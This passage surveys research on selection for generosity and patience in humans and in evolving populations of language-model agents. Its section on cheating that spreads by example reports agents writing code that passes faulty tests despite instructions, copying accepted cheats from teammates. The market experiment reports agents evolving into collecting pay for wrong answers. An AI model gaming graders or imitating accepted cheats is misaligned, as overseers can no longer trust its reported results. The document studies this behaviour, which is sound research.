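The link with children reappeared on only one of the two measures of selfishness, the one Eriksson's team had used, and the link with income did not appear on that measure. The figure for greed overstates the link with children, because younger people were greedier and had had less time to start families. After Hoyer and colleagues allowed for age and gender, it shrank from −0.08 to −0.04. The number of children had a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between people) of 1.26, so a person one standard deviation more selfish than average had about 0.05 fewer children, or one fewer for every 20 such people.

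An older American study avoids the problem of unfinished families because everyone in it was at least 64. Fieder and Huber (2012), in *The Association between Pro-Social Attitude and Reproductive Success*, counted the children of 5,512 people who had left Wisconsin high schools in 1957. Men who had volunteered in the previous ten years had more children than men who hadn't, but women who had volunteered had fewer. In a model that adjusts for education, income and marriage, men who didn't volunteer had about 8 per cent fewer children than men who did, while the difference among women was only half a per cent. Volunteers were better educated and educated people had smaller families, which may mostly explain why the women who volunteered had fewer children.

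### Why this may not be selection

Fieder and Huber recorded volunteering long after most of their subjects had become parents, so having children may have affected volunteering. They admit that mothers of large families may have had less time to volunteer, though they think a helpful attitude mostly reflects personality. Eriksson's team partly dealt with this problem by measuring generosity first and counting children later. But a common cause, such as a secure job or a religious upbringing, could still make people more willing both to give and to have children.

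It is also unclear whether to count having children as a result of generosity or an example of it. Brent Simpson, one of Eriksson's co-authors, says in Neuroscience News' *Have Being Selfish Affects Reproduction and Earnings* that it is debatable how unselfish it is to have more children. Parents may be people who like looking after others, including strangers.

Even if generosity does cause people to have more children, altruistic values will spread this way only if the children inherit them.

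### How heritable generosity and patience are

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. They measure how strongly the trait is correlated within each type of pair, and doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability. For example, if the correlation for generosity were 0.40 in identical twins and 0.275 in fraternal twins, the estimate would be 0.25. This method assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

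Everyday Psych's *The Sirens of Selfishness* puts the heritability of selfishness at around 25 per cent. In the German twin study by Kandler and colleagues, genes accounted for a similar share, about a third, of the differences in children's values. For patience, the most relevant figure is the link of about 0.2 between parents and grown children in the German household survey. It reflects both genes and upbringing, and errors in measuring patience will have lowered it. These figures are imprecise, but heritability would have to be very different to change the conclusion of the next calculation.

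### How fast generosity could evolve

Animal and plant breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation with the breeder's equation,

$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $h^2$ is heritability, and $S$ is the selection differential, the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average when each parent is counted once per child. $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation's average. If farmers breed only from cows that give 10 litres more milk than average, and heritability is 0.25, the daughters will give about 2.5 litres more than average.

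People with more children count more heavily in $S$, so it depends on how strongly the trait goes with family size and on how much family size varies. In standard deviations of the trait,

$$S = r\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\bar w},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the trait and the number of children, $\bar w$ is the average number of children and $\sigma_w$ is its standard deviation. In the Dutch sample these were 0.04 (for generosity, after allowing for age and gender), 1.47 and 1.26, so $S$ is 0.034. With a heritability of 0.25,

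$$R = 0.25 \times 0.034 \approx 0.0086.$$

After four generations, or about a century, the average person would be as generous as someone just above the 51st percentile today. The table shows how this result depends on the two uncertain numbers.

| Correlation with number of children | Heritability | Change per generation (standard deviations) | Years to change by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
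| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 7,300 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.009 | 2,900 |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.017 | 1,500 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.034 | 730 |

Even these figures are probably too high. They depend on the whole correlation coming from heritable generosity and lasting for centuries. If it comes from secure jobs instead, the evolutionary response is zero. Contraception, pensions and women's careers have also all changed who has children within the last hundred years, so the correlation may not last. Everyday Psych expresses hope that humanity is evolving to be less selfish. Pacific Standard reports that Eriksson and colleagues think genes for selfishness may be getting rarer, but that norms and institutions matter more for how selfishly people behave.

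### Crop yields and patience

The best-known evidence that selection may have changed human patience concerns farming. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, argue that people are more patient today if their ancestors lived where crops yielded more for the time they took to grow. Farmers had to plant seed they could have eaten, then wait months for the harvest. In high-yield places, families who could wait ate better and raised more children. Others saw the benefits of waiting and taught their children to do it. Galor and Özak therefore attribute the effect to selection, adaptation and learning.

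Galor and Özak use the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, to test whether good farmland made people patient or patient people moved to good farmland. Potatoes and maize made some land in Europe, Africa and Asia far more productive, which earlier settlers could not have foreseen. Galor and Özak find that places whose climate and soil suited the new crops have more long-term orientation today. Earlier migration can't explain that, but later migration might, since people kept moving after the crops arrived.

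Galor and Özak also compared children of immigrants raised in the same country. Crop yields in the parents' country of origin still predicted the children's patience, which suggests that families pass patience on and that present-day climate and institutions aren't the whole explanation. But this test can't separate genes from upbringing, because parents supply both.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution called the paper "highly speculative". One difficulty is that neighbouring countries share crops, religions and histories, so they don't provide independent evidence. A region with rich harvests may also have developed stable government or better schools, which could have made people patient without any selection.

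The breeder's equation can at least test whether selection had enough time to raise patience. About 20 generations have passed since the Columbian Exchange began. Suppose better crops raised patience by half a standard deviation in that time, or 0.025 per generation. If inheritance was 0.2, $S$ had to be 0.125. With the same spread in family sizes as in the Dutch sample, that requires a correlation of about 0.15 between patience and number of children. This is high by modern standards but plausible where a bad winter could kill a family's children. So selection could have contributed, though learning could have produced the same change much faster. Whichever caused it, such a change would mean that human patience was still changing in recent centuries, whereas Rogers derived his discount rate by assuming that it had reached equilibrium.

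The direction may since have reversed. Galor and Özak link long-term orientation to saving and education. In Fieder and Huber's model, people with a master's degree or more had about 19 per cent fewer children than otherwise similar people with less than a year of college. Education is only partly a result of patience, and studying for longer takes up years in which people could have children. But if patient people now study longer and have smaller families, they may be gaining wealth and influence while their genes become rarer.

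### How much faster culture changes

Falling birth rates show how quickly people's priorities can change. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute the decline in those countries mostly to changing norms about work, parenting, gender roles and leisure, which have made parenthood less central to adult life. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, reports that the decline is now concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and blames modern life for making childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive.

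At current rates, women in South Korea, Singapore and China will have about one child each or fewer, compared with the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population constant. The fall from 2.1 to 1 took less than a lifetime and equals nearly 0.9 standard deviations of family size among the Dutch. At 0.0086 standard deviations per generation, selection would need about 100 generations to shift generosity by the same number of standard deviations. Forecasts of values over the next few centuries should therefore give much more weight to culture than to genes.

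### Religious families and the children who leave

Selection can also act on culture through birth rates, if parents pass on their way of life. In *Church attendance and alloparenting*, Shaver, Power and colleagues (2020) found that English mothers who went to church got more help from fellow believers, and that this help was associated with larger families. Alloparenting is care for children by people other than their parents. When a congregation shares this work, a third or fourth child is easier to manage, so mutual help can spread a faith by making larger families easier to raise.

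How far it spreads depends on how many children stay. Suppose religious couples have $n_R$ children and secular couples $n_S$, a share $\ell$ of religious children leave the faith, and nobody joins. Then religious people's share of the population settles at

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{n_R\,\ell}{n_R - n_S}$$

as long as this is positive, and at zero otherwise. The table assumes that religious couples have 3 children and secular couples 1.5, that a generation lasts 25 years, and that religious people start as 10 per cent of the population.

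| Children who leave the faith | Religious share after 100 years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 48% | 80% |
| 20% | 34% | 60% |
| 40% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 7% | 0% |

A group that has twice as many children as everyone else doesn't increase its share of the population if half of those children leave. But if only a tenth leave, the group grows from a small minority to almost half the population in a century. Selection on genes would hardly change anyone's generosity in that time. Departures may also make the group more cohesive, since those who leave are presumably the least attached to it.

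This favours movements that keep their members, as Crawford's model of fanatics does, but their effect on altruism is unclear. They often ask for great generosity, but much of it goes to fellow members, and a congregation that also spent heavily on distant strangers would have less to spend on its own children. Their concern for the future may likewise be limited to the future of their faith. Secular people who care about all future generations could still gain influence by persuading the children who leave these movements, but they can't rely on this if few children leave and secular people have few of their own.

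### Whether culture is drifting

In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson calls the fall in birth rates the clearest example of a maladaptive cultural trend, because healthy species don't shrink in times of peace and plenty. One explanation is that old habits have become maladaptive. For example, people still pursue status, but this now means years of study and life in a crowded city, which leave less room for children. Hanson thinks a second cause is that cultures have become much worse at correcting such mistakes.

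*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* sets out Hanson's reasoning. Selection among species does more to produce useful adaptations than selection within one, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. A few centuries ago the world had far more separate cultures than today, and famine and war destroyed those with bad norms. Now cultures rarely die and most change happens inside them, so their norms keep changing with little to push them back towards what helps a society survive.

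Hanson asked five language models how much faster cultures would correct their mistakes if selection were as strong as it once was. The median guess was about 5.5 times, which would mean that an error that once lasted 50 years now lasts 275. If that is right, and norms still change at random as fast as before, a simple model puts them typically about 2.3 times as far from the adaptive ones, because the distance grows with the square root of the correction time. In *Directed Culture Trials* (October 2026), Hanson warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

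One commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that plenty of subgroups still have many children, so humanity won't die out, and that if these groups outcompete the rest, that is exactly the kind of cultural selection Hanson wants. Another found it extremely implausible that groups like the Amish would take over the world, and called the prediction a naive extrapolation. A group of 400,000 people that doubled every 20 years would reach 8 billion in about 290 years. But it would have to maintain its birth rate and retain its young people through 14 doublings, long after it had run out of cheap farmland and its members had to find other work.

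A third commenter doubts that "drift" is the right word, since the changes have a direction. Richer and freer people nearly everywhere have chosen smaller families, so individuals may be following their own interests at the expense of their group's. If so, the remedy would be to change what individuals gain from having children, and more competition between cultures would be only one way to do that.

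For altruists, the most important objection to Hanson's argument is that adaptive values aren't necessarily better. Someone who thinks everyone's welfare matters equally might be glad that selection on cultures is weak and want it to stay weak. Hanson can reply that a culture with too few children will eventually be replaced by others, whatever its merits. Both could be right, because weak selection may have let concern for strangers spread without ensuring that it can last.

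### Whether selection produced optimism about the future

Selection might also have shaped the beliefs people use to judge these questions. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, argues that nobody can establish by argument alone that preventing human extinction, or making the future bigger, is good in the long run. The answer depends on many considerations, including what aliens might do with the same space, and there is no evidently correct way to weigh them. Two well-informed experts could therefore disagree just because their intuitions differ.

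Buhler then considers where the optimists' intuitions come from. Their source may be something that makes them accurate. But people who felt that more humans are a good thing may also have had more children, so evolution may have favoured that feeling. If so, the intuitions would exist whether or not they were true. This is an evolutionary debunking argument, an attempt to weaken a belief by explaining its origin without assuming that it is correct. Buhler doesn't claim that this one succeeds, and he notes that it wouldn't show that extinction is good. It might leave people with no justified view either way.

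A commenter named Cody objected that such stories are too easy to invent. Pessimism might equally have helped people survive by alerting them to danger, and having no opinion about the distant future would have saved mental effort. Many people also feel there is no duty to create happy people, which is surprising if evolution gave us a preference for larger populations. Cody thinks it more plausible that evolution gave people the desire to have sex and care for their children, but no view about how many people should exist in a million years.

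Buhler answered that people who don't care about the distant future are irrelevant to his argument, which concerns why those who do care are mostly optimists. Among people who care, those who want humanity to grow seem more likely to have children than those who want it to end. Another commenter objected that distrusting every judgement call would lead to doubt about nearly everything, including the existence of the external world. Buhler replied that he only wants to know whether these particular judgements are reliable.

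Buhler's account of selection is weaker for the belief that people should prevent extinction than for the belief that they should have children, because selection within a population doesn't favour preventing disasters that threaten everyone. Selection could favour the belief in preventing extinction only indirectly, if the temperament that inclines people to hold it also led them to have larger families.

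Even that would require the temperament to be heritable. Buhler considers it trivially true that optimists had more children, and that there was therefore some selection for optimism. Cody replied that Buhler assumes what he needs to prove. Under the breeder's equation, a trait with no heritability doesn't change, however many children its holders have. No one has shown that beliefs about the long-term future are heritable or that evolution favoured them among human ancestors.

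## Experiments with evolving populations of AI agents

Any change that selection makes to human generosity is too slow to observe. Researchers can produce generations of AI agents much faster, and in one early experiment ten generations cost about ten dollars. They can also control exactly what each generation inherits and repeat the process without selection.

The agents in these experiments are language models that repeatedly play a game or do a task. Often all the agents in a population run on the same model and differ only in their instructions or in the strategies they have written for themselves. Selection then acts on those texts and leaves the model unchanged.

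### Gifts that double

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource. The agents were paired in each round, and one agent in each pair could give the other any part of its units. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After 12 rounds, the average agent would have 30,720 units if everyone always gave everything, compared with 10 if nobody gave anything. But an agent could do better at the others' expense by accepting gifts and making none.

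No agent met the same partner twice, so only third parties could return a favour. Donors saw how much the recipient had given in the previous round, how much the receiver of that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back. After 12 rounds the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the survivors for another game. The experiment ran for ten generations. The agents were told that their goal was to end with as many units as possible and that the richer half would survive.

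Over the generations, average wealth rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and fell slightly among GPT-4o agents. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation opened with a gift of 62 per cent and had detailed rules for giving less to stingy recipients, while a GPT-4o strategy from the same generation opened with 6 per cent.

Cooperation rose substantially in only three of Claude's five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation collapses if it starts below some threshold. That would fit the theory of reciprocity, in which helpers do badly until there are enough of them, but five runs are too few to establish that a threshold exists.

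In another version, donors could also spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Claude's agents became richer on average, even though they used this option in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Gemini's agents used it in 14 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

It is less clear that selection caused the rise in Claude's generosity. In Claude's best run, the surviving agents were more generous than the others in six of the ten generations, and chance alone would produce six or more 38 per cent of the time. New Claude agents also often wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read, while new GPT-4o agents wrote less generous ones. Suppose that agents give 50 per cent on average, the six survivors give 51 per cent, and the six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and write ones that give 55 per cent. The next generation then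 gives 53 per cent on average, with one point of the rise due to selection and two due to the newcomers' rewriting.

This rewriting bias is value drift in a consistent direction. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule it out, because they had no comparison group in which agents survived at random. The three models they tested have also long been superseded, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the donor game with newer ones.

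### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the missing comparison. Its agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earned money by solving arithmetic problems. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 agents in a population tried the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task, and new agents inherited only this prompt.

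Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation".

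Under these rules, most early agents were heading for bankruptcy. In the market with fines, an agent breaks even if 80 per cent of its answers are right. The first agents got 37 per cent right, so they lost about 215 units per round and could expect to last about five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and the first agents used about three times as many.

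A third condition had no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and their replacements got rewritten prompts from randomly chosen parents. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
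|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 | 6.7 |

Nobody told the agents how the market paid, that they could go bankrupt or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rules either. If the agents had known the rules, they might have deliberately changed their behaviour to earn more, and nobody could have separated the effects of planning from those of selection. Agents in the token market came to answer briefly without anyone intending it. Their prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market told agents to double-check their work.

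The token market did not penalise mistakes, but accuracy still collapsed. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, and accuracy and answer length had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Selection for short answers therefore also selected for wrong ones. Biologists call characteristics that are linked in this way correlated traits.

The condition without selection shows the effect of rewriting alone. Accuracy rose by 29 points, although an agent in the last round was on average only two or three rewrites away from a founder. With ten runs this rise is not statistically significant, but it may well be real, since rewritten prompts tended to produce longer and more careful answers. If it is real, about half of the 57-point rise in the market with fines might have happened without selection. Accuracy in that market still ended significantly higher than in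 the condition without selection, but token use did not, so selection may have had nothing to do with the rise in token use. The fall in accuracy in the token market is the clearest effect of selection, because rewriting alone seemed to raise accuracy.

Pilgrim and colleagues compare the outcome in the token market to what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, because the agents kept collecting payment for useless work. Boudry could answer that humans set the rules and got the behaviour they paid for. Real customers would also soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times in ten, so the result is more worrying for work that nobody checks.

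The experiment also suggests that altruistic values could spread or disappear without directly affecting fitness. An agent instructed to consider how its work affects third parties may write more than one without those instructions, so a market that charges by length could eliminate them. Concern for others could also spread alongside another trait that selection favours, such as carefulness. The experiment tested neither possibility. It used one model and one kind of task, and its agents never interacted.

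### Tournaments between strategies

In most other experiments, agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are usually those of the two business partners described earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both cheat, and, if only one cheats, 5 for the cheat and 0 for the other. With these payoffs, reciprocating beats always cheating only if the probability of another round is more than one half.

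Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied this probability in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Each of their main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every player played every other player, and each type then multiplied according to the square of its score relative to the average. Each tournament ended with the fifth round of matches. The language models chose their own moves and gave almost 32,000 explanations for their choices.

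With the better pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the results roughly follow this rule. When the chance of another round was 75 per cent, no type gained or lost a place. At 90 per cent, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three while Gemini stayed at two. At 25 per cent, Gemini cooperated in 2 per cent of its moves and ended with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves and died out.

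Both models had instructions to maximise their own score, so the generosity that made the OpenAI model lose might have been poor play instead of kindness, though selection removed it either way. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so a change from two copies to three means little, but Gemini's takeover is too large to dismiss for that reason.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested newer models with a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into computer programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. A simulated population had 12 members, each with one of the three attitudes. Members with higher payoffs were more likely to multiply and replace others, until all had the same attitude. The table shows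 how often aggression took over in 500 runs with the simplest prompt. "Errors" means that each move had a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Two-thirds aggressive at start | Two-thirds aggressive at start, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
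| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected without selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Selection worked against aggression in every column, but only slightly when errors were common and most of the population was aggressive. Errors matter because reciprocators can mistake an accident for cheating and retaliate. With an equal start and no errors, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of four models and three prompt styles, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two.

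These conditions strongly favoured cooperation. In a match of 1,000 rounds without errors, two reciprocators earn 3,000 points each, while a player who always cheats a reciprocator earns only 1,004. Aggressive strategies did better when Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved its strategies by criticising and revising them. Their average payoff rose from 61 to 91 per cent of the cooperative strategies' average, and they took over in 23 per cent of runs from an equal start, up from 2 per cent.

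Newer models behaved similarly to older ones in this game. Aggression took over in 4 per cent of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 per cent with GPT-4o when the runs had an equal start and no errors.

### Larger groups

A reciprocator with one partner can punish that partner by no longer cooperating. In a large group, this also hurts everyone who cooperated. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant in games for groups of 4 or 64. Each person chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. After every few games, each person compared results with one other person chosen at random and might copy that person's model and instruction. Copying was more likely when the other person was further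 ahead.

The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. In a public goods game, the group doubled all contributions and shared them equally. In a collective risk game, everyone escaped a disaster if at least half the group paid to prevent it. In the third game, members harvested a shared resource that recovered only if enough of them held back. The table shows averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the best.

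| Game | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a contributor in a group of 4 gets back half of each unit it gives, compared with about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also suggest that group selection helped cooperation in the small groups. If half the population uses collective instructions, one in 16 randomly formed groups of 4 consists entirely of cooperative assistants, and the high payoffs in these groups attract imitators. Randomly formed groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of cooperative assistants.

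In small groups, contributors get part of their contribution back but still lose half a unit each round, so this return alone can't explain the result. Contributing was probably worthwhile because many of the assistants' strategies were to cooperate only if enough others had done so in the previous round. In large groups, one assistant's withdrawal is hardly noticeable, so the threat of withdrawing is weak.

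The assistants were anonymous and could not communicate, so reputation, contracts and law played no part in the results. Direct rivalry between groups may also help cooperation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that repeated meetings combined with competition between groups sustained cooperation in two small open models, Qwen3 and Phi4. Similarly, altruism spread in Choi and Bowles's simulation because groups fought.

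### Moral types among simulated foragers

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave their agents explicit moral outlooks. The agents, which ran on GPT-5 mini, lived in a text-based world of hunter-gatherers where they could collect plants, hunt together, talk, share food, rob, fight and have children. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared for others in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. Each run started with two agents of each type, and children inherited their parents' type exactly. The table counts the runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. Several types could survive in the same run.

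| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less chance to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed each other because each expected the others to be dangerous competitors.

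Agents with hidden types could still work out each other's motives from their behaviour, which is why the result for hidden types only seems to contradict the theory that hidden motives lead to self-interest. Selfish agents soon revealed their motives by attacking others. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and refused to help, but universal agents helped everyone, so nobody misjudged them. Their motives were in effect visible, and Frank expects good motives to be an advantage when others can see them.

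Zhou and colleagues also defined selfish agents in a way that put them at a disadvantage. Selfish agents had children but never fed them, and newborns started with so little health that they usually needed food from a parent. A person who neglects strangers but looks after his own children would count as kin-focused, and that type did best when food was plentiful. With two founders of each type and only four runs in most settings, luck must also have played a large part.

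### Cheating that spreads by example

Behaviour can spread through a population of agents even if none of them die or reproduce. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid reported 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six leading models. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a good score. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions to report such faults and not to write code that merely produced the answers needed to pass the tests.

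In the first experiment, only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic checker had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. These agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the difference may depend on the setting.

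Agents seemed to treat acceptance as permission. When they read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who saw them cheated anyway. The record also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why rejection didn't stop them.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, and 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheats stayed at 12 per cent. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, cheating also spread among agents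 at DeepMind through a shared library of proofs.

The cheating spread by imitation, not differential survival. Cheating agents did not outlast honest ones or leave more copies, and the models' parameters never changed. In the broad sense in which customs undergo selection, the cheat was a variant that agents copied readily, but it had little effect on the agents' successors. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

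Imitation and selection could combine. If a developer trained the next model on work that the checker had accepted, or kept only the agents with the most accepted work, later agents could inherit a habit that began as imitation. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a training set would have lasting effects. Imitation also works much faster than selection. In the simulated market, populations changed over 25 rounds as agents went bankrupt, whereas one accepted cheat changed how most of a team behaved in the next round.

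### Behaviour, values and later generations

These results don't show what the agents value. In the donor game, the agents had instructions to maximise their own units, and generosity helps them do that if other agents reward it, so a wholly selfish agent might write the same strategy as one that cared about its partners. Zhou and colleagues' universal agents helped everyone because they were instructed to. Their success shows that such behaviour can survive in one simulated world, but not that selection would produce a model that cares about others without being told to.

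Selection also had little variation to act on. In the donor game and the market, it could change what the agents read but not the dispositions the model acquired in training. In the experiments by Willis and colleagues and by Payne and Alloui-Cros, one company's model could displace another's, which is closer to what happens commercially. But such displacement only changes how common existing models are, and can't build up new dispositions step by step.

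In every case, people wrote the scoring rules and ran the program that copied the agents. These are breeder scenarios, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, rather than ecosystems like Tierra. No agent had to find its own computing power or avoid deletion to multiply, so the experiments provide little evidence about which traits would spread among feral AIs. They do show that people can choose a score that favours behaviour they don't want.

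These experiments don't test concern for later generations of agents either. In the donor game, each generation passes on its strategies but none of its wealth, so agents can't sacrifice anything for their successors. In the shared resource game, an assistant that holds back leaves more for later rounds, but the same players harvest in those rounds, so patient self-interest is enough to explain its restraint. The closest test is a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues on how parents and children share food. Kin-focused parents consistently put their offspring first, in extreme cases giving up almost all their own health, while selfish parents kept what they had. But the parents were acting on outlooks they had been assigned, and their children were already alive.

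A direct test could give several groups of agents a resource that the next generation inherits, and score each agent only on what it harvests in its own lifetime. Lehmann's model predicts that restraint would spread if most of a group's successors were copies of its own members and some of those copies settled elsewhere, but not if newcomers replaced most of the group in each generation. The test would also need a control in which survival is random, because a language model that tends to rewrite its instructions in a more responsible tone could produce restraint without selection.
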